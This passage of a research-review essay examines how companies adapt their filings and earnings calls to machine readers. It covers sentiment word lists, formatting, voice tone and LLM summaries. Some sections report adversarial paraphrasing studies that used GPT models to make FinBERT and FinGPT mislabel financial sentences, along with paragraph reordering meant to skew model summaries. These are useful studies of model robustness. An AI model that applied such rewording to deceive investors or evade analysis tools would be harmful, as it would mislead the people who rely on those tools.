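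Companies tend to improve their formatting all at once, when they change how they prepare their filings, rather than a little each year. Cao and colleagues therefore also looked for upgrades, defined as a rise in machine readability of at least one standard deviation from the previous year. Upgrades were more likely after a year of growth in the company's machine downloads. They were less likely at companies that used many long words, which fits earlier research suggesting that some companies make bad news hard to read. Companies with high financing needs again responded more strongly, and this time the difference was clear, with a 0.4% probability that chance would produce it.

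### Faster trades and wider spreads

Cao and colleagues found that trading started sooner after filings that software was expected to download often. The first trade came 9 to 15 seconds sooner for each standard deviation increase in machine downloads, and the first profitable trade also came sooner. The difference was larger when the filing was easier to parse. When they compare each company only with itself, the result for the first trade becomes statistically weak, but the result for the first profitable trade holds up.

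When some traders could act on filings faster, others paid more to trade. A dealer in shares quotes a price for buying and a slightly higher one for selling, and the spread between them is what an investor pays to trade immediately. A dealer who suspects that some customers have already analyzed a new filing will widen the spread to avoid selling too cheaply to people who know more. Cao and colleagues compared spreads minute by minute, from 15 minutes before each filing to 15 minutes after. For each standard deviation increase in machine downloads, the spread widened by an extra 0.14 percentage points after the filing appeared. That is about 19% of the median spread but only 3% of the average, because very wide spreads on some shares raise the average.

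A public document can therefore give the fastest readers an advantage for the first few minutes, because they trade on it before others have opened it. The widening tended to be larger when more software read the filing. Better-formatted filings showed no clear additional effect.

### Tone of voice on earnings calls

Cao and colleagues next applied the same idea to speech. They ran recordings of 43,462 earnings calls, held by 3,290 companies between 2010 and 2016, through an open-source program that scores emotion in a voice. It rates how positive the voice sounds (valence) and how excited it sounds (arousal), each from −1 to 1. Nobody publishes figures on how much software analyzes the audio of a call, so they used machine downloads of the company's filings as a stand-in.

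Valence was 0.28 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of machine downloads, or about 0.07 on the program's scale, compared with an average of 0.33. The effect on arousal was much weaker, and in one version of the test it was indistinguishable from zero. Executives sound happier when they have good results to announce, so Cao and colleagues also accounted for how far earnings had beaten or missed analysts' forecasts, and the valence result hardly changed.

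This is weaker evidence than the wording test. The recordings begin in 2010, about two years after voice-analysis software started attracting investors, so there is no period before then to compare them with. Earnings surprises also reflect only the past quarter, while a cheerful voice may reflect confidence about the next one. Executives also have human listeners to impress. According to Chicago Booth, a study by Baik, Kim, Kim and Yoon of nearly 29,000 earnings calls from 2008 to 2020 found that the market reacted less when executives mumbled or mispronounced words. The researchers suspect that managers may sometimes speak more or less clearly to suit their own interests.

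In the best-known individual account, Man Group chief executive Luke Ellis had himself coached to avoid certain words after realizing that other firms' software could analyze his remarks the moment he made them. Cao and colleagues take the story from a December 2020 *Financial Times* article, in which he called executives' careful wording a "game of cat and mouse". He also said that software can detect a verbal habit that people would miss.

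Investors were looking for such habits. *AI can see through you* (Wilkes, 2021) gives an example from late 2020, when some technology executives were playing down the risk of a computer chip shortage. Evan Schnidman, a specialist in language-pattern software, said that an algorithm had found high levels of uncertainty in their tone. Speakers who have learned to avoid particular words may still sound uncertain.

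### How companies manage their language

Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use* includes some direct testimony about whether companies intended the change, which word counts can't show. Executives at a Canadian insurance company told the editor of a trade magazine that they checked the sentiment of their language with IBM's Watson software. The National Investor Relations Institute, a professional body for staff who deal with shareholders, reported that companies were centralizing their communications to control their choice of words, because trading algorithms might store and use them.

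Nils Paellmann, a former investor relations executive at T-Mobile, described two tactics. The public relations team knew that news organizations used software to write up earnings releases, so it put the information that would make a positive headline first. Paellmann's own team changed as few words as possible from one quarterly report to the next, because some programs flag changes as news. This second tactic has little to do with the LM list, since a company following it would keep a negative word already in the report to avoid making a change.

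Different programs reward different habits, so a company has to guess which ones matter to its investors. It also has to consider how human listeners will react. Paellmann recalled an earnings call on which T-Mobile's famously foul-mouthed chief executive swore much less than usual, and investors phoned to ask what was wrong.

These accounts show that some companies knew software was reading their disclosures and planned for it. Most are hard to date, though, and the insurer and Ellis may have started well after 2011, so the accounts support the general explanation more than the timing.

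### Which changes were improvements

Better formatting is the change closest to a real improvement. A tagged table contains the same figures as an untagged one, but a program is less likely to misread them, so tagging raises both the readability score and how easily software can read the filing. Cao and colleagues call this kind of adaptation innocuous or even welcome. But in the April 2022 version of their paper, an alternative calculation of the readability score showed that filings with more non-machine downloads had less machine-friendly formatting. They suggest that some formats that suit software may be hard for people to read.

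Changes in wording are harder to classify. A company that writes "revenue softened" where it once wrote "revenue declined" is gaming its LM score, because the score improves while the company's prospects stay the same. If it writes "declined" less often because revenue has stopped falling, the improved score correctly reflects the change. If it deletes "late" from a passage about a product that arrived on time, the score becomes more accurate because it no longer counts that word as negative. All three would look the same in Cao and colleagues' data. They found that LM scores predicted share returns less well after 2011, which fits gaming, but published trading signals often weaken for other reasons.

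Some of the changes could make a filing worse even if every sentence remains true. Words such as "possibly" and "approximate" show how much to trust a forecast. A manager who removes them to lower an uncertainty score makes the forecast sound more certain when it is just as doubtful as before. The drop in litigious words is more ambiguous, because companies may be describing their lawsuits more vaguely or may have fewer of them.

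A more positive tone of voice adds no facts about the company, but it may still be useful to investors if it reflects what the speaker expects. Once executives train with a coach to sound positive, neither a listener nor the program that scores valence can distinguish confidence from practice.

### Did the word list cause the change?

Cao and colleagues base their main argument on timing. They ranked each year's filings by machine downloads and compared the top third with the bottom third. The gap between LM and Harvard scores moved in parallel in the two groups until 2011, then fell in the top third relative to the bottom third. Both groups were using fewer negative words over time, so machine readers can explain at most the extra drop in the top third.

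Loughran and McDonald first posted the list in January 2009, but Cao and colleagues count 2009 and 2010 as years before the event. If some companies were already using the list then, the study counts part of their response as pre-event behavior and its estimate is too small. When each company is compared with itself, those with more machine downloads already used slightly fewer LM-negative words before 2011, a difference about two fifths the size of the later change. This may be a sign of early use, but an older difference between companies could produce the same result. Loughran and McDonald's paper had only 10 citations before 2011, which suggests that few people were using the list so early.

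Cao and colleagues reply that the publication date was close to random. Finance papers that reach a journal take about three years on average to get there, with a standard deviation of 1.8 years, so publication is unlikely to have coincided by chance with the year in which companies were about to change their language anyway. This makes it hard to believe that the list merely described a change already under way, but it doesn't rule out some other event around 2011 that affected companies whose filings were heavily downloaded more than the rest.

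The recovery from the financial crisis is the obvious alternative explanation. Cao and colleagues tested it by adding indicators for accounting misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives, and their estimates barely changed. The draft describes this test inconsistently, however, because a footnote lists the indicators as forced departures, restatements and restructurings. If the appendix table is right, they did not control for restructurings, even though use of the word "restructuring" fell the most. All of these events are also rare, so the only controls that capture an ordinary bad year are growth, profitability and share price, which Cao and colleagues measured at the end of the previous year.

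The comparison with the Harvard list would reveal a general shift toward cheerful prose, but it is less useful for telling writing for software apart from a real improvement in business. The Harvard list is a poor gauge of business conditions. Loughran and McDonald (2011) sorted companies into five groups by their share of Harvard-negative words and found no pattern in share returns around the filing date, whereas their own list produced a strong one. A company whose business recovered would therefore use fewer LM-negative words and about as many Harvard-negative ones as before, and a company writing for software would show the same change.

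The regression has another weakness. Larger companies attract more machine downloads, and although Cao and colleagues adjust for size and for non-machine downloads, they assume that each had the same relationship with wording throughout the period. If large companies recovered sooner from the crisis, or hired better communications staff after 2011, part of the resulting change in wording would look like a response to software. A simple check would be to let both relationships change in 2011.

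The SEC's tagging rule is a more serious rival explanation for the formatting results, since it was meant to make filings easier for software to use. But most of the improvement in readability came before the phase-in began in 2009. The average score rose steeply until 2008, then slowly, and leveled off around 2011. Comparing companies within the same year also removes any effect the rule had on all companies at once, but it would not remove the effect of the phase-in if companies with more machine downloads had to comply earlier. The rule is a less likely explanation for the change in wording, because having to tag tables doesn't give companies a reason to avoid the word "restatement".

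Finally, machine downloads may not reliably measure how many investors use software to read filings. Loughran told Quartz that many bulk downloaders are programmers who want text to train their algorithms and have no interest in trading. Random errors of that sort usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so they would not create a false effect. Companies also could not have known their latest download figures, because the SEC released its logs quarterly with a six-month delay. Cao and colleagues repeated the wording test with downloads from a year earlier and got nearly the same result. It is unclear how many companies ever looked at the logs. They may instead have learned about their software readers from their own shareholders, in which case downloads are a proxy for what managers knew.

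The evidence for formatting is stronger than the evidence for wording, because three measures of readership give the same result and non-machine downloads make no difference. Wording shifted slightly in the expected direction at about the expected time, and it shifted more at the companies with the most to gain. But this evidence depends on a single date. Cao and colleagues responded by adding a second, the 2018 release of Google's language model BERT, and found a similar drop in negative sentences as scored by FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text. The same team ran that test, using the same basic design.

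A further study could use the yearly updates to the LM list to test whether companies start to avoid a word when it is added, compared with similar words that stay off the list. It would cover many dates instead of one or two, and neither the end of a recession nor a new filing rule would coincide with all of them.

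## Whether the scores still told investors anything afterwards

Cao and colleagues found that LM scores predicted share returns less well after 2011 than before. If companies caused this by rewording their reports, investors need a different scorer. But the scores may still describe companies as accurately as before if the decline happened only because too many traders were using them.

The change in wording looks too small to have caused this alone. LM scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6 words per 100, and by Cao and colleagues' larger estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in software readership lowered the score by about 0.11. If those shifts were unrelated to a company's prospects, they would add random noise, raising the standard deviation from 0.60 to about 0.61 (the square root of 0.6² + 0.11²). The score's correlation with any real outcome would then fall by less than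 2%. The loss could be larger if companies with the worst news edited the most, or if companies with similar readership responded very differently. Cao and colleagues' estimate captures neither effect.

### Why a signal can fade

Return predictors usually weaken once researchers publish them, as McLean and Pontiff showed in 2016. *Mixed Messages* (Tabatabaei, 2025) cites their work when discussing a famous example, the weeks-long drift in share prices after surprising earnings. That drift has shrunk as more traders have learned to act on the surprise at once.

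Crowded trading and gaming should have different effects. If many funds trade on the same score, the price adjusts soon after the filing appears, leaving little to earn later. But the words are still as closely related to the company's future as before, so the score should still correlate with the immediate price reaction and predict next year's earnings. Gaming makes the words less closely related to the company's future, so it should weaken both relationships.

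The link between the scores and the immediate price reaction faded. *Disclosure Sentiment*, by Richard Frankel (not the economist who worked with Kartik), Jennings and Lee (2022), found that measures software had learned from price reactions did significantly better than word lists. According to *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* (Zheng, Ng and colleagues, 2024), when Frankel, Jennings and Lee extended Loughran and McDonald's sample from 1996–2008 to 1996–2019, the LM score no longer explained the price reaction to 10-Ks. The original result still held for the original years. *The colour of finance words* (García, Hu and Rohrer, 2022) reproduced it to three significant figures.

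These studies measure returns over about four days, which includes even the fastest traders' response, so crowded trading can't easily explain the fading. García and colleagues' explanation is that 10-K releases now move prices much less than they did a decade earlier, perhaps because more people follow earnings calls. Calls often take place a week before the company files its 10-K, so investors have already heard most of the news. Even an honest 10-K would have lost much of its effect on prices this way.

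Next year's earnings are a better test because they don't depend on when investors heard the news. Zheng and colleagues found that the LM score still predicted them in 10-Ks from 1997 to 2018. But most of those years came before 2011, so the older filings may account for the result. Settling this would require estimating the relationship separately before and after 2011, for companies with large and small software audiences.

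### Measuring how negative a word still is

Zheng and colleagues used word embeddings to capture the meaning of the listed words. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers (here 300) that a program learns from the words around it. "Loss" and "deficit" appear in similar surroundings, so they get similar lists. Researchers compare two words by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

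They trained a separate model on each year of three kinds of text: 10-Ks, managers' answers to questions on earnings calls, and financial news. For each model, they averaged the embeddings of the LM-negative words to find a negative center, and did the same for the positive words. They then dropped the words that were closer to the opposite center and recalculated both averages. The remaining step was to score every listed word. For a negative word,

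intensity = similarity to the negative center − similarity to the positive center.

In an invented example, "impairment" might have similarities of 0.30 and 0.05 in one year, so its intensity, the difference between them, would be 0.25. If companies later surround the word with cheerful language, the similarities might become 0.27 and 0.12, and its intensity would drop to 0.15, though a word count would not change.

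The intensity of LM-negative words in 10-Ks fell by about 0.002 a year relative to both calls and news, after adjustments for how common each word was and how far apart the negative and positive centers were. In 10-Ks, the average negative word had a similarity of 0.24 to the negative center and 0.06 to the positive one, so a typical intensity was about 0.18. The gap with news grew by about 0.04 over 21 years, nearly a quarter of that typical intensity. Almost half of that increase came from the words becoming slightly more negative in news. Positive words showed no clear difference between the three kinds of text.

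Zheng and colleagues attribute the decline to managers' efforts to soften bad news. The share of 10-K sentences containing both positive and negative words doubled between 1997 and 2018, which would pull negative words toward the positive center. Managers have far more time to craft a 10-K than an answer on a call, and journalists have no similar reason to soften the news.

Negative words also became 85% more common in 10-Ks over the period. Zheng and colleagues suggest that companies disclosed more because they had become more worried about lawsuits. Cao and colleagues found that companies with large software audiences cut negative words, which is compatible with the overall increase because they compared companies within the same year. But they also saw these words become less common over time in both heavily and lightly downloaded filings, which conflicts with the increase.

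A change in the contents of the 10-K may explain both the extra words and their weaker meaning. Zheng and colleagues analyzed four sections, including risk factors. *How Much of a 10-K Matters?* (Choi, 2026) notes that a separate risk factors section has been mandatory since 2005. A typical risk factor might read "We may suffer losses if we fail to achieve profitable growth." That sentence contains three negative words and two positive ones, but nothing bad has happened. Thousands of such sentences would make negative words a weaker signal in 10-Ks but not in calls or news, even if no manager was trying to influence a score. Repeating the analysis on the MD&A alone would show how much of the decline remains.

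The timing doesn't clearly show that the LM list caused the decline either. After 2011, the intensity of negative words in 10-Ks was 0.032 lower relative to news and 0.014 lower relative to calls, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a response to the list's publication. But a steady decline produces a before-and-after difference at any dividing year. At the yearly rates they estimated, dividing at 2011 would give differences of about 0.022 for news and 0.019 for calls without any response to the list. The actual difference was larger than this for news and smaller for calls. The researchers also found a drop after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules on disclosing weaknesses in internal controls.

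Words on both the Harvard and LM lists lost intensity about twice as fast as words on the LM list alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that managers took the most care with words on both. Since the Harvard list was available long before 2011, that would mean some of the response began earlier. It would also make Harvard words a less reliable comparison group for Cao and colleagues' test.

### Which words still carried information

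Zheng and colleagues next asked whether a word's intensity mattered to investors. Each year, they divided the LM-negative words into three equal groups by intensity and counted how often each group appeared in the MD&A. The table gives the change in each outcome when a company used one standard deviation more of these words. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Strongest third | Middle third | Weakest third | Whole LM list |
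|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-day share return, relative to the market | −0.160%* | −0.090% | −0.018% | −0.148% |
| Next year's earnings, as a percentage of assets | −0.54* | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.51* |
| Odds of accounting fraud next year | +20%* | +4% | −4% | +12% |

Only the strongest third of the words was clearly related to all three outcomes (returns, earnings and fraud). Zheng and colleagues conclude that a word list needs regular updating to stay useful. But the whole list did nearly as well as the strongest third on returns and earnings. Much of the apparent contrast on returns arises because the estimate for the strongest third narrowly passed the threshold for significance, while the estimate for the whole list narrowly missed it. The fraud result is based on only 188 cases at 119 companies.

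The groups also mix words that have weakened with words that were never informative, because a word in the weakest third in 2018 may have been there since 1997. A more direct test of decay would check whether the words that fell out of the strongest third had predicted anything before they fell.

García and colleagues built new lists from share price reactions instead of their own reading. They used transcripts of 85,530 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020, because prices move more than twice as much on the day of a call as on an ordinary day. Their algorithm identified words that appeared more often in calls followed by price rises or falls, and they repeated the process on 500 random samples of 5,000 calls. They added a word to the positive list only if the share of samples in which it was positive exceeded the share in which it was negative by at least 80 percentage points, and they applied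 the reverse rule to the negative list. This excluded words that had matched price changes by chance.

One version of the lists was built from earnings calls up to 2015 and tested on calls from 2016 to 2020. Facts such as the size of the earnings surprise explained 1.7% of the variation in returns. This rose to 2.1% with the Loughran-McDonald (LM) words that weren't on the new lists, 4.6% with the new words that weren't on the LM list, and 5.4% with the words on both. In the version built from all the years, only 48 of the nearly 2,700 positive and negative LM words were on the new lists.

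This suggests that the LM list contains some very good words among many that add little. "Decline" and "loss" had the expected effect, but "question" is also on the LM-negative list, and on a call it usually just introduces the next analyst. "Restructuring", the word whose use fell most in Cao and colleagues' filings, was positive in 31% of the samples and negative in 30%. Investors on calls apparently did not consistently treat it as bad news, so a company that removed it from a 10-K would have improved its LM score but may have hidden very little.

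The new lists kept only part of their advantage on 10-Ks. A one-standard-deviation increase in words on both negative lists was associated with a return about 0.21% lower, compared with 0.06% lower for the other LM-negative words. Single words that only the algorithm labeled negative showed no detectable relationship with returns, although its negative two-word phrases did. The algorithm had learned from calls in many of the same years as these 10-Ks, so this tested it more on a new kind of text than on new events.

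García and colleagues measured returns over the days when the text was released, so a better fit does not mean that an investor could have profited from it, and it isn't evidence of gaming. Even before 2009, word lists chosen by their fit to price reactions would probably have beaten a list chosen by hand. The comparison would have to start in those years to show whether the gap later widened.

### Answers without a script

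Managers have weeks to revise a 10-K but only seconds to answer an analyst's question. They rehearse likely questions, and some have coaches, but they can't check each answer against a word list. This may be why negative words kept their intensity in Zheng and colleagues' sample of answers.

Changes in managers' tone also still predicted results. *When Managers Change Their Tone, Analysts and Investors Change Their Tune* (Druz, Petzev and colleagues, 2020) found that when managers used more negative words on calls than before, their companies later had lower earnings and greater uncertainty. This held after accounting for changes in the negativity of the press release and of the analysts' questions, so the managers' own words added information. Analysts and investors reacted too little, and a trading strategy based on the change in tone earned abnormal returns.

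A drop in negativity only weakly predicted better results. The theory of cheap talk would suggest this asymmetry, since managers have reason to sound cheerful whether their news is good or bad. They gain nothing by sounding gloomier, so their gloom is more believable.

More recently, in *Which Voices Move Markets?*, Sidhu, Fan and Pishgar (2026) used FinBERT to score 6.5 million sentences from calls held by S&P 500 companies between 2015 and 2025, and compared the results by speaker. In calls before 2023, analysts' tone had a correlation of 0.128 with the share price change around the call, compared with 0.078 for chief financial officers and 0.042 for other executives. The other executives spoke half of all the sentences and sounded the most positive. They weighted the speakers by these correlations and kept the weights fixed for calls from 2023 onward. The correlation between the combined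 score and returns rose from 0.115 to 0.142, with no sign of decay.

Analysts have less reason than executives to flatter the company, but they also speak after seeing its results. The returns are measured from the market close before the call to the close after it, so they include the reaction to the earnings release. An analyst who has just read bad results will sound worried, and the share price will fall for the same reason. The combined score still predicted returns after Sidhu and colleagues accounted for the earnings surprise, so this shared reaction to the results is less likely to be the whole explanation. They did not separate executives' prepared remarks from their answers, so the low figure for executives can't show whether unscripted speech is more revealing.

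On these calls, the LM score added no detectable information beyond the FinBERT score. A word list can therefore be obsolete even where companies have not weakened it, because a better scorer already captures what it measures.

### When two documents differ in tone

An investor can also compare a company's statements with each other. Tabatabaei measured the difference in tone between a company's earnings press release and the accompanying earnings call. When the two differed, the share price tended to fall over about the next two months, and profitability and revenue growth later declined. Company insiders also sold more shares in the week after the announcement. Share prices did not drift downward after announcements with a consistent tone.

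Tabatabaei argues that managers create the mismatch on purpose to make bad news harder to interpret. Mismatched announcements were followed by less trading and wider spreads. This fits uncertainty among investors better than disagreement, which usually increases trading. Mismatches were also more common when the company was performing poorly.

Tabatabaei had a language model write a press release from each call transcript to check that the mismatch was more than noise. These releases matched the tone of the calls much more closely than the real ones did. That is to be expected, because the model had only the transcript, while the company wrote its release before anyone had asked a question. A manager who prepares an upbeat release and then faces hard questions would produce the same mismatch without planning it. The sales by top executives are also ambiguous, because many took place under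 trading plans that executives can adopt only when they have no inside information.

The mismatch between a release and a call can be a useful warning whether or not managers intend it. It might become less useful if companies learned that investors were looking for it, since Tabatabaei's test shows that software can easily write a release that matches a call.

### How much investors lost

10-K wording probably cost investors little money, because tone explained little about prices to begin with. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of four-day returns, the full set of measures explained about 5.5% of the variation whichever group of negative words they used. An investor who replaced the LM list with the strongest third of its words would have explained almost no more of the variation.

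Several teams using overlapping samples have found that the whole-list LM score is no longer reliably related to price reactions to 10-Ks, so this is fairly certain. The evidence that companies caused the change by rewording their filings is much weaker, because the measured shift in word counts is small, investors now get most of the news earlier, and the score was still clearly related to later earnings in data that run to 2018. Gaming may have done more damage to individual words and companies than these averages show.

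Any such damage may also be limited to the wording. Cao, Liang and Moon argue in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions* that software readers could have the opposite effect on the financial statements and leave managers less discretion, because figures are easier to verify than style.

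## How companies write now that language models read their filings

Companies can look up the words on the LM list, but they have no such list for software that reads whole sentences. Google's BERT interprets each word in context, so a classifier built on it can treat "We expect no restatement" as good news. Swapping a few known words may no longer be enough, but a company can still run a draft through a similar model and revise it until the score improves. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that investor relations departments already test their drafts with software.

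### Fewer negative sentences after BERT

Cao and colleagues used BERT's release in 2018 as a second test of their theory. They ran the MD&A of each 10-K through FinBERT, which labels whole sentences, and calculated the share of sentences it marked as negative. They compared how that share changed at companies whose owners were more likely to use AI with how it changed at companies whose owners were less likely to.

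The older download logs stop in 2017, so the test uses the paper's two measures based on a company's investors, AI Ownership and AI Talent Supply. These measures end in 2019 and the test leaves out 2018, so it compares 2016 and 2017 with 2019 alone. It covers about 6,500 company-years, far fewer than the word-list test.

Negative sentences fell more at companies that ranked higher on either AI Ownership or AI Talent Supply. Assuming the units implied by the tables, AI Ownership ten percentage points higher was associated with about 0.4 fewer negative sentences per 100, or two fewer in an MD&A of 500 sentences. If there were no real relationship, a result this strong would occur by chance about 3% of the time for AI Ownership and far less often for AI Talent Supply.

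Two earlier years are too few to show that the companies had been moving in parallel, and anything unusual about 2019 could distort the result. The test also lacks a comparison like the Harvard list. FinBERT is likely to mark many sentences containing "declined" or "restatement" as negative, so a company that was still cutting LM-negative words would have improved its FinBERT score without trying to. Comparing the LM and FinBERT scores for the same filings could show whether the FinBERT score improved more than cutting those words would explain.

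The timing is also a problem, because the paper that introduced this version of FinBERT appeared in 2020, so few companies, if any, can have tuned their 2019 filings to it. They may have been writing for other models based on BERT. The result is decent evidence that companies with AI-equipped owners kept softening their language, but weak evidence that they had learned to write for software that reads context.

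### How far rewording can move a score

In an experiment on deliberate rewording, *Sentiment Spin* (Leippold, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to reword sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, which people had labeled as positive, neutral or negative. Word lists failed on close to 99% of the reworded negative sentences, while models like BERT were robust to the changes. Writers could always easily find a synonym missing from a public list, but GPT-3 reduced the effort of doing so for a whole document, which is the cost c in the inflation model.

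Researchers soon found ways to fool the better machine readers. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) used the newer GPT-4o to attack FinBERT and FinGPT, two language models adapted to finance. GPT-4o paraphrased each sentence, and the researchers selected versions that kept the meaning but were unfamiliar to the classifier. The study was published in the *Journal of Banking and Finance* in 2026, and Johnsen's *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means* gives its main figures.

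| Measure | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the PhraseBank, original wording | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy on the PhraseBank, reworded | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Labels changed, PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Labels changed, financial news on Twitter | 54% | low forties |
| Labels changed, other financial news | 50% | low forties |

The original accuracy was inflated because FinBERT had been trained on the PhraseBank. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that the same is true of several finance models. Rewording changed even more of the labels on sentences from other sources. Both classifiers relied heavily on individual words. They could miss a rise in profit that was clear only from the figures, and FinBERT sometimes treated a shrinking loss as bad news.

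A changed label does not necessarily help the company, though. FinGPT's most common error was to downgrade positive sentences to neutral, which happened to 35% of them in the Twitter set, and no company would want that. The percentages therefore measure how fragile the classifiers are, and a company that wanted only improvements would have fewer rewordings to choose from. The researchers also needed access to the classifier, and although FinBERT is public, a hedge fund's own model usually isn't.

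In *tripping up sentiment indicators*, Klement doubts that such attacks are practical, because funds take their text from official sources and news feeds that an attacker would have to break into. That protects a fund from outsiders, but not from a company that writes the official text itself.

Other researchers have reported similar weaknesses. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 93.4% success rate for its attacks on financial language models including FinBERT. *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* (Schwab and Kriebel, 2026) reports that small, neutral changes to borrowers' descriptions in loan applications substantially altered the credit model's output.

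Companies have so far moved their scores much less than these results would allow. If a fifth of the sentences in an MD&A are negative and rewording stops the classifier from flagging 30% of them, the negative share would fall by 6 percentage points. That is about fourteen times the drop that Cao and colleagues associated with ten points more AI Ownership. But their data end in 2019, before GPT-3, when a company would have needed people to do the rewriting. The data therefore can't show how companies behave when rewriting is almost free.

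The reward for writing for machine readers is also uncertain. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* compared twelve sentiment models and found no significant relationship between any model's scores and the next day's share returns. Prices may already have reacted by then. Even so, a fund that waits a day would have little reason to trade on such a score, and a company would have little reason to inflate it for that fund.

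FinBERT is also small by current standards, and Johnsen notes that trading systems still use it because it is cheap to run. Many investors now ask a general-purpose model about a whole filing, and a company can try to influence the answer in more ways than by rewording sentences.

### Writing with AI, for AI and against it

Discussions of AI and company reports often fail to distinguish three activities. A company writes with AI when a language model drafts some of the text. It writes for AI when it expects a model to be among the readers and makes the text easier for the model to use. It misleads AI when it arranges the text so that a model gives investors a wrong impression.

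Each can happen without the others. A lawyer might have ChatGPT draft a section on lawsuits with only a future judge in mind. An accountant might tag tables by hand so that software reads them correctly. A manager can move an unwelcome paragraph to a place where models tend to overlook it without using AI. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* describes an "AI loop" in which companies use AI to write text that they expect AI to read. That certainly happens, but we can't tell how often by counting AI-written sentences, because the count doesn't measure whom they were written for.

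### Advice on writing for language models

Much of the professional advice is about being found and quoted correctly. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* reports on a study of 20 listed European companies by two universities and nexxar, a firm that produces digital annual reports. The team gave AI systems more than 2,500 prompts and examined over 24,000 sources cited in the answers. Companies that published their annual report as structured web pages received 3.05 times as many citations as those that relied mainly on PDFs. Answers about them were also accurate more often (71% versus 54%).

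If those figures hold up, this is the kind of improvement Cao and colleagues found in formatting. A web page labels its headings and table cells explicitly, while software often has to reconstruct them from the layout of a PDF. However, 20 companies is a small sample, and those that pay for a web version may also be larger or better covered elsewhere. Nexxar's chief executive wrote the article, so he has an interest in the conclusion. A cleaner test would be to publish the same report in both formats and ask the same questions about each.

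CommPRO also gives advice on tone. Its article concludes that companies seeking visibility in search and AI summaries do well with streamlined language and muted sentiment. It draws on a graduate student's study of 36 MD&As that four large companies published over nine years. When a company used less negative and less uncertain language than usual, more people searched for its shares online. With only four companies, it is hard to rule out that they wrote more positively in years when business was better. A company that followed the advice in a bad year would be gaming the systems that read its filings.

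Regulators would like to know when a company crosses that line. *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) presents a framework in which an AI model scores disclosures for signs that companies have optimized them for machines. But plain sentences, consistent terms and a clear structure help people as well as software. Without some filings whose purpose is known, the score can't distinguish disclosures written for algorithms from those that were simply well edited.

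### What a model overlooks

A company can also make some sentences in a filing less likely to reach the investor without changing them. Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 that some companies draft their filings so that AI models will miss or play down what executives don't want to highlight. The article names none of these companies and gives no count, so the evidence is anecdotal, though plausible.

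Its best evidence that the method could work is a classroom exercise run by Bradford Levy, who studies AI and financial markets at the University of Chicago. Students try to get more favorable responses about a company from language models. They may move paragraphs or whole sections of the company's disclosure but not rewrite them. Other students then try to undo the bias. Order can matter because some models pay less attention to the middle of a long document, a weakness that also affects models used as judges.

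The exercise shows that order can matter, but the article doesn't report how much the answers changed or which models the students used. Companies also have less freedom than the students because a 10-K's sections have a set order, so a company has more room to rearrange paragraphs within a section than to move the section itself. Still, under the inflation model, reordering is a very easy form of inflation. Every statement remains true and in the document, which would make it harder for a shareholder to claim that the company hid anything.

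Language models can also make it harder for companies to bury bad news. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, had GPT-3.5 summarize about a fifth of the MD&As and earnings calls from 2009 to 2020. The MD&A summaries were about a quarter as long as the originals, and their tone explained share price reactions considerably better than the tone of the originals did. Documents shrank more when companies had reported losses, which fits the old suspicion that managers pad bad news.

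Disney's November 2022 earnings call was an extreme case. The chief executive spent part of it talking about the company's upcoming centenary and a family visit to Disneyland. The summary left out the visit but kept the streaming business's losses.

The summaries also exaggerated tone, making somewhat positive documents more positive and negative ones more negative. A company with a near-neutral report might therefore gain more from a slight change of tone among investors who read only the summary. Kim and colleagues' January 2024 draft carries a notice that they are re-evaluating their data, methods and conclusions, so all of this is provisional.

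*Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a study by Grieser, Cookson, Fathollahi and Venugopal that tracks what four language models leave out and add when they summarize risk disclosures and earnings calls. If models regularly drop the same kind of fact, a company can learn where to put the facts it would rather not discuss, which would be harder if the omissions were random.

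### When companies say less

Software that invents facts may give companies a reason to publish less. Companies don't have to publish earnings forecasts, though many do. In the standard theory, companies find it hard to stay silent because investors assume that a company with good news would announce it, and so treat silence as a bad sign. Companies with mediocre news then prefer to disclose it too, until only those with the worst news have nothing to gain by disclosing.

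Bertomeu and coauthors, in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, add an AI reader to this theory. A manager knows the company's value and either reports it truthfully or stays silent. Investors who read for themselves sometimes miss a report. Investors who use AI always receive the report if there is one. If the manager stays silent, the AI makes up a plausible value, and these investors can't tell that it did.

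Suppose, for example, that the value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that people never overlook a report. If every investor is a person, practically every manager reports. If the investor has a 50% chance of using AI, the model's formula implies that managers with values below about 0.29 stay silent. Managers at that threshold get the same average price whether they report or stay silent.

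| Manager's choice | Price from a human reader | Average price from an AI user | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Stay silent | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The human reader notices the silence and pays 0.15, the average value of all the silent companies. The AI user receives an invented number, which is above 0.29 about 71% of the time and so could pass for a real report. When the number is lower, the AI user knows it is invented, because no manager would have reported it. The AI user also discounts real reports, since any of them might be invented, and pays only 0.25 for a true 0.29. Both effects give managers more reason to stay silent. If every investor used AI, managers would report only above-average values.

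Bertomeu and coauthors tested the central assumption by asking GPT-3.5 for the 2020 earnings forecasts of 100 companies, only half of which had issued one. They ran 100 queries per company. GPT-3.5 made up a forecast in 61.5% of its answers about companies that hadn't issued one. It also failed to give a forecast in 23.3% of its answers about companies that had.

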